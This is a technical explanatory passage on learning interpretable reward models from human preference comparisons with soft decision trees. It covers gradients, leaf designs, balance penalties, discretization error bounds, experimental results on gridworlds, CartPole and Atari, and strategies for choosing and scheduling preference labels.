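The gradient measures how the loss changes with each parameter. The loss falls at a rate of 1 − P, here 0.36, as the winner's return increases, and rises at the same rate as the loser's return increases. Because a return is a sum of rewards, these rates also apply to the reward at every timestep of each trajectory.

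At the leaves, timesteps combine. Let N(A, leaf) be the sum of A's path probabilities to a leaf, which is the number of timesteps A spends there on average. The derivative of the loss with respect to the leaf's value is

−(1 − P) × [N(winner, leaf) − N(loser, leaf)]

A leaf value therefore rises if the winner spent more time in the leaf than the loser did. In the near leaf, N is 3.08 for A and 2.49 for D, a difference of 0.59. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises the near value by 0.36 × 0.59, or 0.21, and lowers the far value by the same amount.

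At a node, each timestep's reward changes with the node's weighted sum at the rate

β × (path probability of the node) × p(1 − p) × (reward on the left − reward on the right)

where the last two terms are the average rewards of the subtrees below. To get the effect on a particular weight, one multiplies by the input that the weight belongs to. In the example, the timesteps at 1.5 metres are less decided than those at 0.5 metres, so p(1 − p) is larger for them (0.235 against 0.149). D has four such timesteps and A has one. Lowering their probability of "near" therefore costs D more than A. The same gradient step changes the bias from 2 to 1.91 and the weight from −1 to −1.30. The node is now undecided at 1.47 metres instead of 2, and with the leaf values held fixed, P rises from 0.64 to 0.70.

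A node learns little or nothing when any factor in the formula is close to zero. The path probability is small if few inputs reach the node, and p(1 − p) is close to zero if p is near 0 or 1 for every input. The last factor is zero if both sides give the same reward, so if all the leaves start with identical values, the nodes get no gradient until the leaf values differ.

### Credit by gradient and credit by averaging

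Each label pushes the predicted rewards of all the winner's timesteps up equally and all the loser's down equally, so gradient descent initially distinguishes between timesteps no better than uniform credit assignment does. The results differ because the pushes combine in shared leaves. If A and B each spend one timestep far from the goal, those two timesteps cancel in the comparison between them, whereas uniform credit assignment gives A's far timestep a credit of 0.75 and B's 0.25. A label's pushes also shrink as the tree learns to predict it, so the labels that the tree still gets wrong have the most influence.

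The corridor example from the previous section shows how much this can matter. One trajectory passes through the corridor to the goal, one stays elsewhere and one stays in the corridor, and uniform credit gives the corridor a third of the goal's reward. We can fix three leaves with sharp boundaries and train only their values, starting from zero, on two labels that prefer the trajectory that reaches the goal to each of the others. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the goal is worth 2.45 more than elsewhere and the corridor only 0.28 more, which is 11% of the goal's advantage. With further training the corridor's share keeps shrinking, because the goal's lead grows while the corridor's stays close to 0.28.

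Without the trajectory that stays in the corridor, the corridor and the goal receive identical gradients, so gradient descent cannot separate them any better than averaging can. The method makes better use of comparisons that distinguish two explanations, but it still needs those comparisons to be in the data.

In exchange, the designer loses a simple explanation of where each leaf's reward comes from. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says averaging has the advantage that a reader can trace each leaf's reward back to a return estimate and a timestep count for every trajectory. The leaf values of a trained soft tree can't be traced this way, because each is the sum of many small gradient steps taken while the nodes were also changing.

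### Class leaves and range leaves

Kalra and Brown tried two leaf designs, and both keep the reward within limits that the user sets.

For a class leaf, the user lists the possible rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. The leaf stores one adjustable score per listed reward, and a softmax (the exponential of each score divided by the sum of the exponentials) turns the scores into probabilities. During training, the leaf's value is the average of the listed rewards, weighted by these probabilities. For a range leaf, the user gives only a minimum and a maximum. The leaf has two scores, and its value lies between the two limits:

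v = (1 − q) × minimum + q × maximum

where q is the probability that the softmax assigns to the maximum. If the listed rewards are just 0 and 1, the formulas for a class leaf and for a range leaf from 0 to 1 are identical during training. They differ only when the tree has to commit to one answer: the class leaf then picks 0 or 1, while the range leaf keeps its intermediate value.

The designs behaved very differently with more than two rewards. Kalra and Brown built a 5-by-5 gridworld in which every cell shows a handwritten digit from 0 to 3, and the true reward for entering a cell is the value of its digit. They trained a tree of depth 2, with four leaves for the four digits, on comparisons between trajectories. With class leaves, two leaves always had 0 as their most probable reward and the other two always had 3, so none stood for a 1 or a 2. The internal nodes all learned almost the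 same visual feature. With range leaves, the nodes learned different features, and the leaves settled at 0.05, 0.53, 2.14 and 2.96 for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, although the labels contained no reward values.

A class leaf can produce any average that a range leaf can, so lack of capacity does not explain why class leaves failed. The gradient may partly explain it. The score of a listed reward changes in proportion to its probability times its distance from the leaf's current average. In a leaf that starts with equal probabilities, the average is 1.5, and a push upwards changes the four scores in the proportions −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. If the leaf should output 2, its average can reach 2 while 3 gains the most probability. Because the loss depends only on the average, it then gives no gradient to move probability from 3 to 2. This would explain the top classes, but not why the nodes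 learned the same feature.

With range leaves, the user also needs to know only the limits of the reward, not every value in between. Kalra and Brown argue that even the limits are arbitrary, because multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. For the added constant, this holds only if the agent cannot change the length of an episode. The width of the range also affects training. If two trajectories differ in a single timestep and rewards run from 0 to 1, their returns differ by at most 1, so the tree cannot give the correct label a probability above 0.73. Training on such pairs pushes the leaves towards the ends of the range.

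### Leaves that no input reaches

Kalra and Brown found another problem when they trained trees of depth 2, with convolutional nodes and range leaves from 0 to 1, on the Atari games Beam Rider and Breakout. In the Beam Rider tree, one branch never received any frames. They tried three random seeds, with batches of one pair and of ten, and every tree trained without a remedy used its branches unequally. In the Breakout tree, both lower nodes sent every frame to their left leaf, so two of the four leaves were unused and only the root split the frames.

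Frosst and Hinton had met the same problem in their classifiers and traced it to the sigmoid. Once a node sends nearly everything one way, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and so is the gradient that could correct it. The unused leaf also gets almost no gradient, so its reward stays close to its starting value and is not learned from the labels. If the agent later reaches states unlike those in the training data, the node may send them to that leaf, and the agent then receives this unlearned reward. Anyone interpreting a soft tree should therefore first add up the path probabilities at each leaf over the training data and disregard the values of leaves whose total is close to zero.

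Frosst and Hinton's remedy, which Kalra and Brown adopted, is a balance penalty. For each node, one computes the average share of its inputs that goes left, counting each input by its probability of reaching the node:

α = Σ P(node | x) p(x) / Σ P(node | x)

The penalty, added to the loss, is

C = −Σ λ [0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α)]

with the sum running over the internal nodes. The bracketed part costs 0.69 when a node splits its inputs evenly, 1.20 when it sends 90% one way and 2.31 at 99%. The penalty can also free a stuck node. If a node gives every input the same probability p, the penalty pulls on its weighted sum with a force proportional to p − 0.5. At p = 0.99, that is 0.49, while the factor p(1 − p) in the label gradient is only 0.01.

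The assumption that each node should split its inputs evenly becomes less reliable further down the tree. Frosst and Hinton point out that a low node may receive only two classes of unequal size, so they made the penalty weight λ proportional to 2^(−d), where d is the node's depth. Low nodes also receive few inputs in each batch, which makes α noisy, so Frosst and Hinton averaged α over more batches for deeper nodes. Both changes improved accuracy.

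In the Beam Rider reward tree, the penalty brought all the leaves into use, but the agent scored worse with the soft reward. On Breakout, the two lower nodes ended up with routing probabilities between 0.499 and 0.5 for every frame, and Kalra and Brown conclude that the penalty was too heavy. This can happen because α is an average, so a node that makes no decision and gives every frame a probability of 0.5 each way gets the same perfect score as a node that sends half its frames each way.

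They also tried the penalty on the four-digit gridworld to make the class leaves specialize. The leaves did not specialize, and the penalty degraded the node heatmaps, which show how much switching each pixel on or off changes the routing. With batches of 50 pairs of single images, the heatmaps became heavily pixelated. With 50 images per trajectory, or 5,000 per batch, they were slightly clearer but still much harder to read than without the penalty.

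### Choosing the size and parts of the tree

The user has to settle the depth, the type of node, the type of leaf, the reward values or range, and whether to add the penalty. Kalra and Brown chose as follows:

| Task | Numbers per input | Depth | Nodes and leaves | Node type | Leaf type and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2 | 2 | 3 and 4 | weighted sum | class: 0, 1 |
| Gridworld, digits 0–1 | 784 | 1 | 1 and 2 | weighted sum | both, 0 to 1 |
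| Gridworld, digits 0–3 | 784 | 2 | 3 and 4 | both | both, 0 to 3 |
| Gridworld, digits 0–9 | 784 | 4 | 15 and 16 | weighted sum | both, 0 to 9 |
| Beam Rider, Breakout | 28,224 | 2 | 3 and 4 | convolutional | range: 0 to 1 |

In the gridworlds, the tree is just deep enough to have a leaf for each digit. Ten digits need depth 4, because depth 3 gives only eight leaves. An Atari game has no such count, so its depth is a guess. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the tree's inputs are the cart's position and the pole's angle. The tree has only 17 parameters, three for each node and two for each leaf. Kalra and Brown trained it on 2,000 pairs of 20-step trajectories, with another 200 pairs for validation. Deeper trees did no better. The ten-digit tree has the same simple nodes but 11,775 node parameters, so a person has to read it through heatmaps or example images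 rather than as a list of rules.

On the four-digit gridworld, Kalra and Brown found that trees with convolutional nodes were about as easy to interpret as trees with weighted sums, and they recommend convolutional nodes only for larger images. Their results favour range leaves whenever the reward can take more than two values. A sensible approach to the penalty is to train without it first, check which leaves the data reach, and add the penalty with a small λ only if some leaves stay empty.

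Kalra and Brown presented the method at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2024, and nobody seems to have published another soft-tree reward model in 2025 or 2026. Soft trees are still used for policies. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), for example, trains one by gradient descent to choose bridge management actions. Another approach to readable reward models is to predict the reward through concepts that people can name. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) do this in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* and test it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between language model answers. Their model needs people to annotate some of the concepts, so it selects the annotations expected to be most informative. A soft tree needs no such annotation, but somebody has to work out after training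 what each node responds to.

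## Discretizing a soft tree and what it costs

A trained soft tree sends every input to every leaf and averages the leaves' rewards, so explaining why one frame received a reward of 0.7 requires working through all the leaves. Discretization replaces this average with yes-or-no decisions through two changes, which cause different errors. The first uses the reward of one leaf instead of the average, as Kalra and Brown do when they compute the hard reward. The second reduces the weighted sum in each node to a comparison of one feature with one threshold. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* makes both changes at once, for trees that choose actions.

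### Using the reward of one leaf

For example, a tree might have four leaves with values 0, 0, 1 and 0 from left to right. For one input, the root goes left with probability 0.6, the left node below it goes each way with probability 0.5, and the right node goes left with probability 0.9. The path probabilities are then 0.30, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.04, and the soft reward is 0.36. The third leaf is the most probable, so the hard reward is 1. But a person who starts at the root and follows the more likely branch goes left, where both leaves have value 0.

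Kalra and Brown prefer the hard reward for interpretation because a reader can trace it to a few binary decisions. That works only if taking the more likely branch at each node leads to the most probable leaf. It always does when that leaf's path probability is above 0.5, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed any of its factors, so every branch on the path must also have a probability above 0.5. When the leaf's path probability is below 0.5, someone checking the tree by hand may get a different reward from the one the agent receives. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* avoids this by replacing each sigmoid with a yes-or-no test on the same weighted sum, so the program follows the same branches as the reader.

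The size of the error has a simple limit. Let P* be the path probability of the most probable leaf and v* its reward. Then

soft reward − hard reward = Σ P(leaf) × (v(leaf) − v*)

The most probable leaf adds nothing to this sum. The other leaves have a total probability of 1 − P*, and no leaf's reward can differ from v* by more than the width of the reward range. Therefore

|soft reward − hard reward| ≤ (1 − P*) × (maximum − minimum)

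In the example, the actual gap equals the bound of 0.64, so no tighter bound exists in general. A tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, so P* can be as low as 1/2^d. The largest possible gap is therefore 50% of the range at depth 1, 75% at depth 2 and 94% at depth 4.

This bound holds for range leaves. Class leaves add a second error because they also replace their average reward with the most probable listed reward. For example, a leaf that assigns probability 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.4 to a reward of 0 has an average of 0.6 but outputs 1, even for an input that reaches it with certainty. For class leaves, P* in the bound has to be multiplied by the probability of the chosen reward.

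### How the gaps add up over a trajectory

Gaps between soft and hard rewards can reverse a predicted preference when they differ between states. In episodes of fixed length, a gap that was the same in every state would be harmless because it would change all returns equally. Suppose trajectory A spends four timesteps in the state above, for a soft return of 1.44, and trajectory B spends four in a state with path probabilities 0.50, 0.02, 0.46 and 0.02, for a soft return of 1.84. The soft tree gives B a probability of 0.60 of being preferred. With hard rewards, A's return is 4 and B's is 0, and the probability that B is preferred drops to 0.02. If the rater did prefer B, the loss on this label rises from 0.51 to 4.02.

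The bound also identifies predictions that discretization cannot reverse. The order of two trajectories is guaranteed to stay the same if their soft returns differ by more than the sum of (1 − P*) times the reward range over every timestep of both. Here the sum is 4 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.50 = 4.56 and the soft returns differ by only 0.40, so the bound does not rule out a reversal. The check takes one pass through the labelled data and no reinforcement learning, so a designer can run it before deciding whether to use the hard reward.

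Training can also shrink the gaps. The bridge paper divides each node's weighted sum by a temperature T, the inverse of the steepness β, and lowers it during training:

T(s) = T₀ × (T_min / T₀)^(s/S)

where s is the current stage and S the number of stages. With a start at 1 and an end at 0.01, T is 0.1 halfway through. A weighted sum of 0.05 then gives a routing probability of 0.51 at the start, 0.62 halfway and 0.99 at the end. Starting at 0.01 would not work, because the gradient would almost vanish for most inputs. Kalra and Brown describe no such schedule, so nothing in their training specifically favours decided nodes.

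### Reducing each node to one feature

A tree with yes-or-no decisions can still be hard to read if each decision depends on a weighted sum of many features. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* therefore keeps only the feature with the largest weight in each node. It sets that weight to 1 and the others to 0, and divides the threshold by the original weight so the test applies to the raw feature.

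Suppose a node has weights 0.8 and 0.6, no bias, and inputs of −0.1 and 1. The weighted sum is −0.08 + 0.60 = 0.52, so the input goes left. Without the smaller weight, the sum is −0.08 and the input goes right. The direction reverses whenever the dropped terms have the opposite sign to the rest and are larger in total. A steeper sigmoid doesn't prevent this reversal. With β = 100, the soft node sends this input left with near certainty, so the bound from the previous step would be close to zero, but the reduced node still sends the input right. The input's reward can then change by the full width of the reward range.

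A weight's size is a poor measure of a feature's importance because it depends on the feature's units. If a designer records height in centimetres instead of metres, the same test needs a weight a hundred times smaller, and the procedure might drop height for that reason alone. Scaling all features to a similar spread before training reduces this problem. The paper's formula also selects the largest weight rather than the one with the largest absolute value, so taken literally it would keep a weight of 0.5 and drop one of −3.

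The paper measured the cost of both changes together by comparing the average returns of policies before and after:

| Task | Soft tree | Discretized tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

Discretizing a soft tree barely hurts its performance on CartPole, but on lunar lander the tree loses its ability to land. On wildfire tracking, where two drones have to stay close to two spreading fires, the discretized tree still did better than the neural network.

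Even the CartPole result did not hold in another study. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, discretized soft policy trees in the same way. Their average return fell from 500 to 128 on CartPole and from −310 to −1,343 on the pendulum swing-up task. Neither paper discretized the trees one step at a time, so it is unclear whether losing leaves or losing features caused the drop in performance. Testing an intermediate version, with yes-or-no tests on the full weighted sums, could settle this.

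The bridge paper reduces the number of features during training instead. It adds the sum of the absolute values of all node weights to the loss, which pushes unimportant weights towards zero. If all of a node's weights are close to zero, the node sends every input the same way, and the program removes it. A second pass removes branches whose conditions contradict each other, such as a branch for x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 below one that requires x₁ + x₂ > 5.

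Kalra and Brown do not reduce their reward trees to single features, which would make little sense for images. Their results therefore cover only the first change, from averaging over all leaves to using one leaf.

### Soft and hard rewards on digits and CartPole

In the digit gridworlds, Kalra and Brown measured the share of 25,000 held-out preference labels that each reward model predicted correctly. They also measured the return of an agent trained on the learned reward, as a percentage of the best policy's return, averaged over 100 gridworlds. An agent acting at random earned between 7% and 8% of the best policy's return.

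| Digits and measure | Class leaves, soft | Class leaves, hard | Range leaves, soft | Range leaves, hard | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1, return | 92.37% | 82.27% | 99.98% | 100% | 98.2% |
| 0–3, labels | 77.57% | 77.10% | 96.49% | 94.10% | 99.21% |
| 0–3, return | 71.7% | 71.7% | 98.06% | 95.27% | 99.5% |
| 0–9, labels | 72.71% | 68.46% | 90.83% | 81.78% | 92.40% |
| 0–9, return | 79.6% | 79.6% | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |

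With range leaves and soft rewards, the trees are almost as accurate as the neural network, which has two convolutional layers. Hard rewards make the trees less accurate, especially with more digits. The share of incorrect labels rises from 3.5% to 5.9% on four digits and from 9.2% to 18.2% on ten.

The bound suggests why. The tree for ten digits has depth 4, so P* is a product of four routing probabilities instead of two. If each probability is 0.9, P* is 0.81 at depth 2 and 0.66 at depth 4. The reward range is wider (9 instead of 3), and the trajectories have 10 steps instead of 5. Under these assumptions, the largest possible gap in a trajectory's return grows from about 3 to about 31. The differences between true returns also grow, so the bound overstates the effect, but each added level lets the hard reward differ more from the soft one.

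On ten digits, discretizing the tree lowered the agents' return by 4.4 points and label accuracy by 9. An agent mostly needs a reward that separates clearly better cells from worse ones, so a reward that confuses two digits of similar value can still lead it to the right part of the grid. Label accuracy is therefore a more sensitive test of what discretization loses, but return is a better guide to whether the loss matters.

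Class leaves performed much worse, but most of the shortfall was there before discretization. On four digits, the nodes of the class-leaf tree had already learned routing probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the soft and hard rewards were almost identical and both poor.

In the two-digit task, the only rewards are 0 and 1, so class leaves and range leaves are equivalent during training and their soft rewards should perform equally well. However, class leaves reached 92.37% and range leaves 99.98%. Something other than leaf type, perhaps the random starting weights, must have caused this gap of almost 8 points, which is larger than the loss from discretizing the range-leaf trees on four or ten digits. Averaging over 100 gridworlds doesn't measure how much results vary between trained trees, so the exact size of those losses is less certain than the decimal places imply.

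On CartPole, hard rewards cost nothing. Kalra and Brown trained ten agents on each reward and tested them over 100 episodes of 200 timesteps, with the cart starting near the centre as in the training data:

| Reward | Mean return (standard deviation) | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 190.9 (28.1) | 200.0 |
| Hard tree | 200.0 (0.0) | 200.0 |
| Neural network | 156.3 (59.0) | 179.5 |
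| Ground truth | 200.0 (0.0) | 200.0 |

The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the runs, which keeps a few extreme runs from dominating. The neural network's mean was low because of three of its ten agents, which appear to have forgotten a skill they had learned. Agents trained on either the soft or the hard version of the tree fail when the cart starts near the edge of the track.

### Atari and the claim that soft rewards work best

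For Breakout and Beam Rider, Kalra and Brown trained agents for 10 million timesteps on the soft and the hard reward of two trees, one trained with the balance penalty and one without. They compared them with T-REX, a reward model from 2019 with four convolutional layers, whose preference data they reused. Each entry summarizes ten random seeds with 100 test episodes each:

| Reward | Breakout, mean (SD) | Breakout, interquartile mean | Beam Rider, mean (SD) | Beam Rider, interquartile mean |
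|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, no penalty | 20.2 (34.4) | 12.8 | 237.2 (322.2) | 94.9 |
| Hard, no penalty | 50.0 (105.3) | 16.6 | 189.4 (284.6) | 64.1 |
| Soft, penalty | 83.5 (130.9) | 29.3 | 39.9 (40.7) | 30.2 |
| Hard, penalty | 51.5 (100.6) | 15.0 | 107.6 (288.2) | 7.6 |
| T-REX | 58.3 (42.4) | 48.9 | 323.1 (335.9) | 254.9 |

Kalra and Brown conclude that the soft reward performs best. The highest tree score in each game does come from a soft reward, but from the tree with the penalty on Breakout and the tree without it on Beam Rider. Comparisons of soft and hard rewards from the same tree are more mixed. The soft reward had the higher mean in two of four comparisons and the higher interquartile mean in three. The hard reward did better on both measures on Breakout without the penalty, and had the higher mean but the lower interquartile mean on Beam Rider with the penalty.

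None of these differences is large compared with the spread between seeds. For Breakout without the penalty, the difference is 30 and its standard error, with ten runs per mean, is about 35. The other three differences are between 0.35 and 0.75 standard errors, and a difference usually has to reach about two standard errors to count as evidence. Ten seeds are too few to rank soft and hard rewards on these games.

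The comparison with T-REX is somewhat clearer, because T-REX had the highest interquartile mean in both games. The best tree on Breakout had a higher mean than T-REX (83.5 against 58.3), but a few very good runs raised it. Beam Rider is a weak test of any of these rewards, because agents trained on the trees and on T-REX often moved to one end of the screen and never fired.

### Too sparse, or no longer the same reward?

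Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards sometimes do worse because they are too sparse. A soft reward changes slightly whenever the frame does, so the agent gets some feedback on almost every move. A hard reward stays constant until the input crosses into another leaf, so the agent may act for a long time before its reward changes. Their paper presents this as a trade-off between giving the agent frequent feedback to learn from and keeping the reward simple enough for people to read.

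The alternative explanation is that discretizing the tree changes the function that training fitted to the labels and makes it worse. The gridworld accuracy figures support this. On ten digits, the hard reward got twice as many held-out labels wrong, and sparse feedback can't explain that because predicting a label involves no agent. Each step in a gridworld also has its own reward, so sparsity is unlikely to have caused the lower returns there.

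For Atari, there is little evidence either way. Sparsity should hurt the Breakout tree trained without the penalty most, because that tree sends frames to only two leaves and its hard reward has only two values. Yet the hard reward scored higher on that tree, although the results are too noisy for a firm conclusion. In the Breakout tree trained with the penalty, the two lower nodes split every frame almost evenly, so no leaf's path probability can exceed about 0.5. The bound therefore allows a gap of at least half the range on every frame, which makes a loss of fidelity plausible. Kalra and Brown report accuracy on held-out labels only for the gridworlds, so readers can't check whether the Atari trees also lost accuracy.

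Scoring every finished agent on the soft reward, the hard reward and the game's own score could separate the two explanations without training any new agents. If agents trained on the soft reward collect more hard reward than agents trained on the hard reward, then the hard reward was difficult to learn from, consistent with the sparsity explanation. If agents trained on the hard reward collect more of it but score lower in the game, then they learned well but the reward itself was wrong.

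A second experiment would add a shaping term to the hard reward, equal to the discounted change in an estimate of how promising a state is. This term provides frequent feedback without changing which policy is best, so it should help if the reward is too sparse and do little if the reward is wrong.

### Training with hard decisions from the start

All these losses arise because the user deploys a different tree from the one optimized in training. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) attributes this mismatch to selecting single features and making the sigmoid infinitely steep. One remedy is to make hard decisions during training.

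The straight-through estimator is the usual way to train a yes-or-no test, which has no useful gradient of its own. The program makes hard decisions when it computes the output but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. Suppose a node's weighted sum is 0.2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.55. The program rounds this to 1 and sends the input fully to the left. To update the node, it uses the sigmoid's slope, 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25, instead of the rounded function's slope of zero.

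Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023), in *GradTree*, used this estimator to train axis-aligned trees by gradient descent. Their trees outperformed existing methods on binary classification and were competitive with them on problems with more classes. Marton, Grams and colleagues applied the method to policies in SYMPOL. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature, but uses only the feature with the highest score. The program thus makes both changes, to one leaf per input and one feature per node, in every training step. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) uses the same estimator for both changes in trees that choose an agent's actions.

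SYMPOL kept almost all the performance it showed in training. Marton, Grams and colleagues measured the performance gap between the trained policy and the one finally used, and found a gap of 3.1 standard deviations for discretized soft trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL. On the pendulum, SYMPOL averaged −323, close to the soft tree's −310 before discretization. On lunar lander it averaged −57, better than the other trees but far below the neural network's 241. Its trees averaged about 50 nodes after redundant paths were removed, so reading them takes some patience. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) keeps discretized soft trees as a baseline for SYMPOL and adds results with a second reinforcement learning algorithm.

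*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) describes a weakness of the straight-through estimator in trees that predict numbers, as reward trees do. When the estimator is applied to the choice of leaf, the prediction uses one leaf, but the gradient for the nodes depends on the values of all leaves, including those far from the input's path. Each input trains only the chosen leaf. If a node later sends the input to a different leaf, that leaf has not been trained on it and predicts badly, so training tends to send the input back. Many leaves therefore stay almost empty. On the CTSlice dataset, only 8 leaves received more than 180 training examples each.

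Their alternative starts by averaging the four most probable leaves and gradually reduces the number to one. It then freezes the nodes and continues training only the leaves. With this method, twenty leaves on CTSlice received more than 180 examples, and the error fell from 1.45 to 1.09. The method had or tied for the lowest error on thirteen of fifteen datasets. It improved on the straight-through version by about 4% on average, but made no difference on several datasets.

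Each stage of Panda and colleagues' method computes gradients for exactly the function it evaluates, so they call the method free of approximation. But going from several leaves to one still changes the function, and training the leaves at the end has to make up for that. Their trees use a weighted sum in each node and a linear formula in each leaf, which makes them harder to read than a reward tree with one number per leaf.

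Nobody appears to have published a reward tree trained with hard decisions by gradient descent. Marton, Grams and colleagues cite the reward trees of Kalra and Brown but train only policies. The closest work is *DT-PBO*, which fits hard trees to comparisons of single items without gradients.

The method might transfer more easily to rewards than it did to policies. SYMPOL needed larger and larger batches to keep training stable, because the agent's data change as it learns and one altered split near the root sends many states to new leaves. With a fixed set of preference labels, the data no longer change. Altered splits remain a problem, and they may be worse for rewards, since one split can change the reward of many timesteps in a trajectory at once.

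The last stage of Panda and colleagues' method would be easy to add to an existing soft reward tree. After switching to hard decisions, one keeps the nodes fixed and refits the leaf rewards to the labels. A trajectory's return is now the sum, over all leaves, of the number of timesteps in the leaf times the leaf's reward, so fitting the Bradley-Terry model becomes an ordinary logistic regression with one unknown per leaf. In the example with trajectories A and B, a rater's preference for B would raise the first leaf's reward and lower the third's. A tree of depth 2 has four rewards to fit, and the limits of the reward range would keep them finite. Kalra and Brown did not try this, so their hard-reward scores use leaf rewards that were fitted for the soft average.

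## Growing the tree from fixed data or during learning

The fitting methods described so far take the labelled trajectories as given, but a tree can learn only about behaviour that appears in them. One option is to record a fixed set of trajectories, fit the tree to it and then train the agent. The other is to label the agent's own trajectories while it trains and refit the tree as they come in. Bewley and Lecue call these the offline and online settings and handle both with one algorithm.

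### Two loops

The offline loop has four steps:

1. Record a set of trajectories.
2. Pick a pair, show it to a rater and store the label.
3. After every 60 labels, refit the return estimates and the tree, and use them to decide which pairs to show next.
4. When the label budget runs out, fix the tree and train an agent on it.

In the online loop, the agent trains from the beginning:

1. The agent completes an episode, earning reward from the current tree, and its trajectory joins the dataset. The first tree is a single leaf with reward 0.
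2. After every ten episodes, a rater labels a batch of pairs.
3. Refit the tree to all the labels so far, and let the agent continue with the new reward.
4. After a preset number of trajectories, fix the tree and let the agent continue training without further labels.

Offline growth is easier to organize. Many raters can share the work, and the designer can read the finished tree before any agent acts on it. But the recorded set must already contain good behaviour. Bewley and Lecue took theirs from a pilot agent trained on the ground-truth reward, the known function that the tree is supposed to recover. They admit that this is somewhat contrived, since a designer who had that reward would need no labels, and suggest recording agents that seek out varied behaviour instead.

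A tree grown online can start from trajectories that are all poor, as long as some are better than others. But the rater has to stay available during training, and the agent influences what the rater sees. If an early tree wrongly gives some region a low reward, the agent will tend to avoid that region, and later trajectories may never reveal the mistake.

### Choosing pairs by optimistic returns

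Two hundred trajectories form 19,900 pairs. Bewley and Lecue estimate that a person can label about ten pairs a minute, so an hour of labeling covers about 600 pairs, or 3% of the total. They use these labels mainly on trajectories that might be very good.

To find those, the algorithm also stores the variance v of the credits in each leaf. A trajectory's optimistic return adds λ standard deviations to its predicted return:

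optimistic return = Σ n(leaf) · r(leaf) + λ · √(Σ n(leaf)² · v(leaf))

Here n(leaf) is the number of timesteps the trajectory spends in a leaf, r(leaf) is the leaf's reward, and Bewley and Lecue set λ to 2. In the example of the robot and its goal, the near leaf has a variance of 0.047 and the far leaf 0.059:

| Trajectory | Predicted return | Standard deviation | Optimistic return |
|---|---|---|---|
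| A | 2.06 | 0.69 | 3.45 |
| B | 1.19 | 0.76 | 2.70 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.97 | 2.69 |

C gains most because it spends all its time in the leaf with the more scattered credits. Bewley and Lecue define a pair's weight as the sum of its two optimistic returns, shifted so that the lowest-ranked eligible pair gets zero. The chance of showing a pair is proportional to its weight. If all three pairs were still unlabelled, A and B would be shown 51% of the time, A and C 49%, and B and C never. With plain predicted returns, the split between the first two pairs would be 60% to 40%.

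Bewley and Lecue give three reasons for this optimism. It directs labels to trajectories whose value is uncertain. It exposes overestimates, because a leaf with too high a reward attracts comparisons that can correct it. It also concentrates labels on distinguishing good behaviour from very good behaviour, so that an agent has a reason to keep improving after it reaches mediocre performance.

The variance is only a rough measure of uncertainty, because it describes how much the credits in a leaf differ, and more labels don't necessarily reduce that. The algorithm will keep requesting labels for a leaf that mixes timesteps from good and bad trajectories, even after it has estimated the leaf's average precisely. The extra labels may still be useful, since such a leaf may need another split. Bewley and Lecue report no direct comparison with randomly chosen pairs.

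Bewley and colleagues went back to random choice, comparing each new trajectory with randomly selected older ones, and found this satisfactory. But in one of their tasks, the oracle (a program that computes labels from the ground-truth reward) favoured a distance of 20 from another aircraft, and the best tree had no distance threshold below 43.3. They suggest that choosing pairs more actively might pick up such details.

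### Scheduling the labels

In online growth, the first trajectories are available for comparison from the start and the last ones only at the end. If a rater gives the same number of labels after each new trajectory, and the program draws pairs at random from all those available, early pairs get far more labels than late ones. Bewley and Lecue show that the expected number of labels for a pair is proportional to

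n_max / (m − 1) − 1

where n_max is the final number of trajectories and m is the position of the pair's later trajectory in order of arrival. With 200 trajectories, this gives 19 for a pair whose later member is the 11th trajectory and 1 for a pair whose later member is the 101st. Much of the budget would therefore go to behaviour from an agent that has barely begun to learn.

Their schedule corrects this with two rules. Each pair in a batch must include at least one trajectory recorded since the previous batch, so every pair is eligible in exactly one batch. The size of a batch is then proportional to the number of pairs that become eligible in it. With f new trajectories per batch and a total budget of k_max labels, batch b receives

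k_b = k_max × [f²(2b − 1) − f] / [n_max(n_max − 1)]

labels, rounded to a whole number. For 600 labels, 200 trajectories and batches of ten trajectories, the denominator is 200 × 199 = 39,800. The first batch gets

600 × (100 × 1 − 10) / 39,800 = 1.36, or 1 label,

and the twentieth gets

600 × (100 × 39 − 10) / 39,800 = 58.6, or 59 labels.

The second and third batches get 4 and 7 labels. Halfway through the trajectories, the rater has given 145 of the 600 labels. The formula also covers the offline case, where all 200 trajectories arrive in one batch, so f equals n_max and the batch gets all 600 labels.

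The derivation ignores the optimistic weights and the ban on repeated pairs, so the real distribution is only roughly even. The designer also has to know both totals in advance. The agent starts with very little guidance because its first ten episodes earn no reward and the next ten depend on a single label.

Bewley and colleagues instead collect about five labels after every trajectory, or 1,000 labels on 200 trajectories. Every comparison includes the newest trajectory, so a pair whose later member is the m-th trajectory has about a 5 / (m − 1) chance of being labeled. That is 50% for the 11th trajectory and 5% for the 101st. Early pairs still have an advantage, but it is smaller, at ten to one between these two examples. The paper doesn't examine whether this affects the tree.

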